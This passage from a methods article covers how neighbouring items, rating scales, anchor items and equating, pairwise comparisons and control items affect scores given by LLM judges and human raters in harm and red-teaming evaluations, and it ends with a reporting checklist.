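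Voting takes a lot of computation for what it achieves. In Xie and Alanwar's experiments, averaging the model's probabilities over nine orders left 49 to 60% of the flips, little better than the majority votes described earlier. Adjusting the cut-off corrects only a general change in strictness, and with the closed moderation model it did not reduce the number of changed decisions.

An evaluator comparing two systems can mix both systems' responses in every batch. In the earlier red-teaming example, the attack success rate fell by 45 points when the judge saw each response alone, but by 20 or 60 points when it scored the old and new versions as separate sets. In mixed batches, the cut-off moves for both versions. The rate still falls by 45 points, from 70% to 25%, if responses rated 4 start to count as successes, and it falls by 35 points, from 45% to 10%, if responses rated 5 stop counting.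 The comparison is fairer, but each version's rate depends on the other version's responses.

### Anchor items and equating

Evaluators can also give the judge fixed reference points by putting one scored example for each level of the scale in the instructions. The examples should be the same for every set.

Anchor items help an evaluator measure the shift and correct for it. The evaluator includes the same items with known scores in every set, without marking them as anchors or showing the judge their known scores. If the anchors score lower in one set than in another, the evaluator can estimate how the judge's scale has shifted and convert the other scores accordingly, which is called equating.

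Suppose 20 anchor responses average 5.0 when the judge scores them alone, with a standard deviation of 2.0. Among very harmful responses, the same anchors average 4.2, with a standard deviation of 1.6. Linear equating treats two scores as equivalent if they lie the same number of standard deviations from the anchors' average:

(equated score − 5.0) / 2.0 = (score in the set − 4.2) / 1.6

A response that scores 6.6 in the harmful set is 1.5 standard deviations above the anchors' average there, so its equated score is 5.0 + 1.5 × 2.0 = 8.0. A score of 2.6 becomes 3.0. If the evaluator only added back the average difference of 0.8, these responses would get 7.4 and 3.4, and the scale would still be compressed.

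There need to be enough anchors to cover most of the scale and give a reliable average shift, and they need to be spread among the same neighbours as the other items. If the shift varies between anchors with a standard deviation of 1, the average has a standard error of about 0.22 with 20 anchors and about 0.7 with two. An evaluator with two anchors per batch should therefore correct the whole set at once rather than each batch separately. Equating can't restore the right order if the neighbours have raised some scores and lowered others.

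### What anchor essays did for LLM graders

Sunkavalli measured the benefit of human-scored anchors in his August 2026 audit of essay graders. The twelve models' average scores for the same essays differed by up to 219 points out of 1,000. Each call contained one essay, so neighbouring essays didn't cause these gaps, but anchors can correct a constant error whatever its cause. Sunkavalli fixed the main hypotheses and analyses before collecting data, but he added the tests of remedies later and calls them exploratory.

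For each test, he used some human-scored essays as anchors and measured the models' errors on 400 others. The table shows the root-mean-square error, averaged over the models.

| Correction | Anchor essays | Error in points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 191 |
| Add a constant | 10 | 167 |
| Add a constant | 30 | 162 |
| Add a constant | 100 | 160 |
| Linear equating | 100 | 154 |
| Equipercentile equating | 100 | 178 |

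Adding a constant achieved most of its possible improvement with ten essays, though 30 to 100 seem safer. The difference between adding a constant and linear equating was too small to be sure of. Equipercentile equating, which matches scores of equal rank, did worse because it fitted the quirks of the anchor sample.

A large error remained after correction with anchors, because anchors can't fix disagreements about individual essays. With a pass mark of 600, Amazon's Nova Lite, the most severe of the cheap models, wrongly failed 56% of all the essays, judged by the human scores. After a correction based on 100 anchors, it wrongly failed 10% and wrongly passed 16%, so about a quarter of its decisions were still wrong.

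Anchors are more effective at keeping a scale steady when a provider updates a model. Correcting each version with 100 anchor essays reduced the false 133-point drop between two Claude Sonnet versions to 0.1 points on average. An evaluator can detect such changes by scoring the same essays with both versions. Twenty essays were enough to detect four of the five version changes at least 86% of the time, but the smallest change, of 19 points, required about 100.

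Sunkavalli also tested a remedy for the halo effect, in which a general impression of an essay influences the scores on all criteria. Six cheap models scored 125 essays on five criteria, using a separate call for each. The median leftover correlation between criteria, a measure of halo, fell from 0.31 to 0.16, and five of the six models improved. Separate calls can also change the level of the scores. One of Padolsey's models gave an argument 5 out of 5 for clarity when it scored only clarity and 4 when it scored several criteria together. Anchors therefore need to be scored in the same format as the items they help to correct.

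Caching also makes separate calls cheaper. If the instructions and essay come first and the criterion last, the shared text in five calls to Sonnet 5.5 costs 1.25 + 4 × 0.05 = 1.45 times its normal price for one call, instead of five times.

### Examples shift scores too

Scored examples in the instructions also shift scores, but if every prompt uses the same examples, their influence is the same for every set, whereas neighbouring items vary from set to set. The examples may still make the judge too harsh or too lenient overall, which the evaluator can measure and correct with human-scored anchors.

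This argument assumes that the examples don't come from the set under test. It also doesn't justify using examples that make the judge worse, so an evaluator should test the prompt with and without them. The prompt should include the same number of examples for each score level. When items are scored in a batch, examples don't stop neighbouring items from influencing each other's scores. They may weaken that influence by giving the judge something else to compare items with, but nobody seems to have measured this.

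### Why a different rating scale doesn't solve the problem

Changing the scale can move scores considerably without removing the influence of neighbouring items. In *Change the Number, Change the Answer*, Jo, Kim and Hee (2026) had five recent models score the political leaning of news sentences, the sentiment of film reviews and the toxicity of online comments on 16 scales. The scales differed in how many points they had and whether they allowed decimals or negative numbers. Changing one of these features moved scores by about a tenth of the scale on average and put about 20% of texts in a different third of it (29 to 40% for toxicity). Adding a detailed rubric made almost no difference.

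Toxicity ratings were especially sensitive to negative numbers on the scale. The models seemed to treat 0 as "not toxic" even on scales where it was the midpoint, and they gave high toxicity scores to far more comments on those scales. Jo and colleagues therefore recommend a scale that starts at "none" for qualities like toxicity, which makes sense for harm ratings too.

The set's composition did not cause these shifts, since the prompts asked for a score for one text. Changing the scale also doesn't remove the neighbours from a batch. In the earlier example of Parducci's formula, a response got 6.5 in a mild set and 3.5 in a harsh one on a scale from 0 to 10. On a scale from 1 to 5, it would get 3.6 and 2.4, so the gap is 30% of the scale in both cases. A coarser scale only makes the shift less visible. If neighbours lower every impression by 0.4 points and the judge rounds to whole numbers,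 about 60% of scores will stay the same and about 40% will fall by a full point.

Changing the scale between two sets would add a second source of error, so evaluators should choose one and keep it.

### Comparing items in pairs

A judge can also pick the better of two responses instead of scoring each one. A general change in strictness then has little effect, because it applies to both responses. But a response's win rate still depends on its opponents. Suppose a response beats weak opponents 90% of the time and strong ones 30% of the time. It wins 78% of its comparisons if 80% of its opponents are weak, but only 42% if 20% are weak.

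Rating systems such as Elo, which comes from chess, adjust for this by estimating every response's strength together:

chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + *e*^(strength of B − strength of A))

This adjustment is the Rasch model with an opponent in place of a question. It works if a single number describes each response's strength. If a response does well against long-winded opponents and badly against equally strong terse ones, its rating will still depend on how many of each it meets. The ratings are also relative, so they can show that one response is more harmful than another, but not that either is harmful enough to count.

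Pairwise comparison also has position effects, because each pair is a batch of two. In Padolsey's tests of eight models, mostly from 2025, the models chose the second response about 61% of the time. Abstract labels such as "ID_123" reduced this preference by 4 to 7 points but generally did not remove it. The judge should therefore compare each pair in both orders. Prompt wording also matters: changing only the wording of the comparison prompt reordered one model's Elo ranking of haiku.

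A fixed panel of opponents with known scores solves part of the problem. If every response is compared with the same ten opponents, some of them close to the cut-off for harm, the results no longer depend on the rest of the set. The panel also requires far fewer comparisons. With 1,000 responses and each pair shown in both orders, it takes 20,000 comparisons, while comparing every response with every other takes 999,000.

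### Human raters

Human raters remember earlier items, so the evaluator has to control what they see. Raters should all train on the same scored examples until they agree reasonably well with the known scores. The practice items should have a similar mix to the real ones, and everyone should get the same kind of feedback, since Lyu and colleagues found that its effects can outlast the practice.

Each rater's queue should contain a similar mix of systems, topics and likely severities throughout the day. If one rater gets all the replies from the old chatbot and another gets all those from the new one, the evaluator can't tell whether a difference in scores comes from the chatbots or the raters. Breaks reduce fatigue and are important for people who read disturbing material, but a rater who has seen mild replies all morning may well come back from a break with the same standard. Rereading the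 scored examples after each break is a quick precaution.

Seeded control items are anchor items for human raters. The evaluator mixes a steady number of them into the queue and tracks their average score over time. If single ratings have a standard deviation of 1, the average of 20 control items has a standard error of 0.22, so a half-point drift should be visible within a day or two. Raters shouldn't be able to recognise the control items, and correcting raters on the spot could shift their standards further.

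Control items can also keep clear cases from becoming rare. If only 20 of 1,000 replies are clearly harmful, adding 225 harmful replies from an archive raises the share to 20%. The evaluator leaves the added replies out of the results. This means scoring 22.5% more replies, but it addresses the cause of the shift in Levari's experiments. Warnings and a prize for consistency did not prevent the shift in those experiments.

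### Choosing a red-teaming set

A red-teaming set should have the same mix of items as deployment if the evaluator wants to know how a whole system will perform there, including a judge or moderators who read items one after another. Moderators who perform well when half of the messages are dangerous may use a different threshold when only one in a thousand is.

To compare versions of a chatbot, the evaluator should use the same prompts for each version. The judge should still score each response alone, because a safer version gives milder responses, which changes the context in which the others are judged. If that isn't possible, the evaluator can mix the new responses with a fixed collection of archived ones. Developers may learn to handle a fixed set of prompts without making the chatbot safer in general. To check for this, the evaluator can add new prompts each time, but should report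 the results for those prompts separately.

An evaluator can still estimate the deployment rate from a fixed set by weighting each category by its share in deployment. Suppose attacks succeed 10% of the time in one category and 40% in another, and each category makes up half of the set. The overall rate on the set is 25%. If the first category makes up 95% of attacks in deployment, the expected rate there is 0.95 × 10% + 0.05 × 40% = 11.5%. The evaluator can change the weights later without rerunning the evaluation, provided that the other items in the set did not influence the scores.

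### A reporting checklist

A report on a scored evaluation set should state:

- how many items shared a prompt or conversation, in what order, and whether the judge could see its earlier verdicts
- the average, range and distribution of scores in the set, and how the evaluator formed the batches
- the judge's exact version and settings, and the dates of scoring
- the full rubric, scale and examples, and whether any of them came from the set under test
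- how many decisions differed from isolated scoring and between two random batches, next to the number that changed when only the labels or wording did
- the anchor items' scores in each set, and the raw scores alongside any equated or adjusted ones
- for pairwise comparisons, who the opponents were and whether the judge saw both orders
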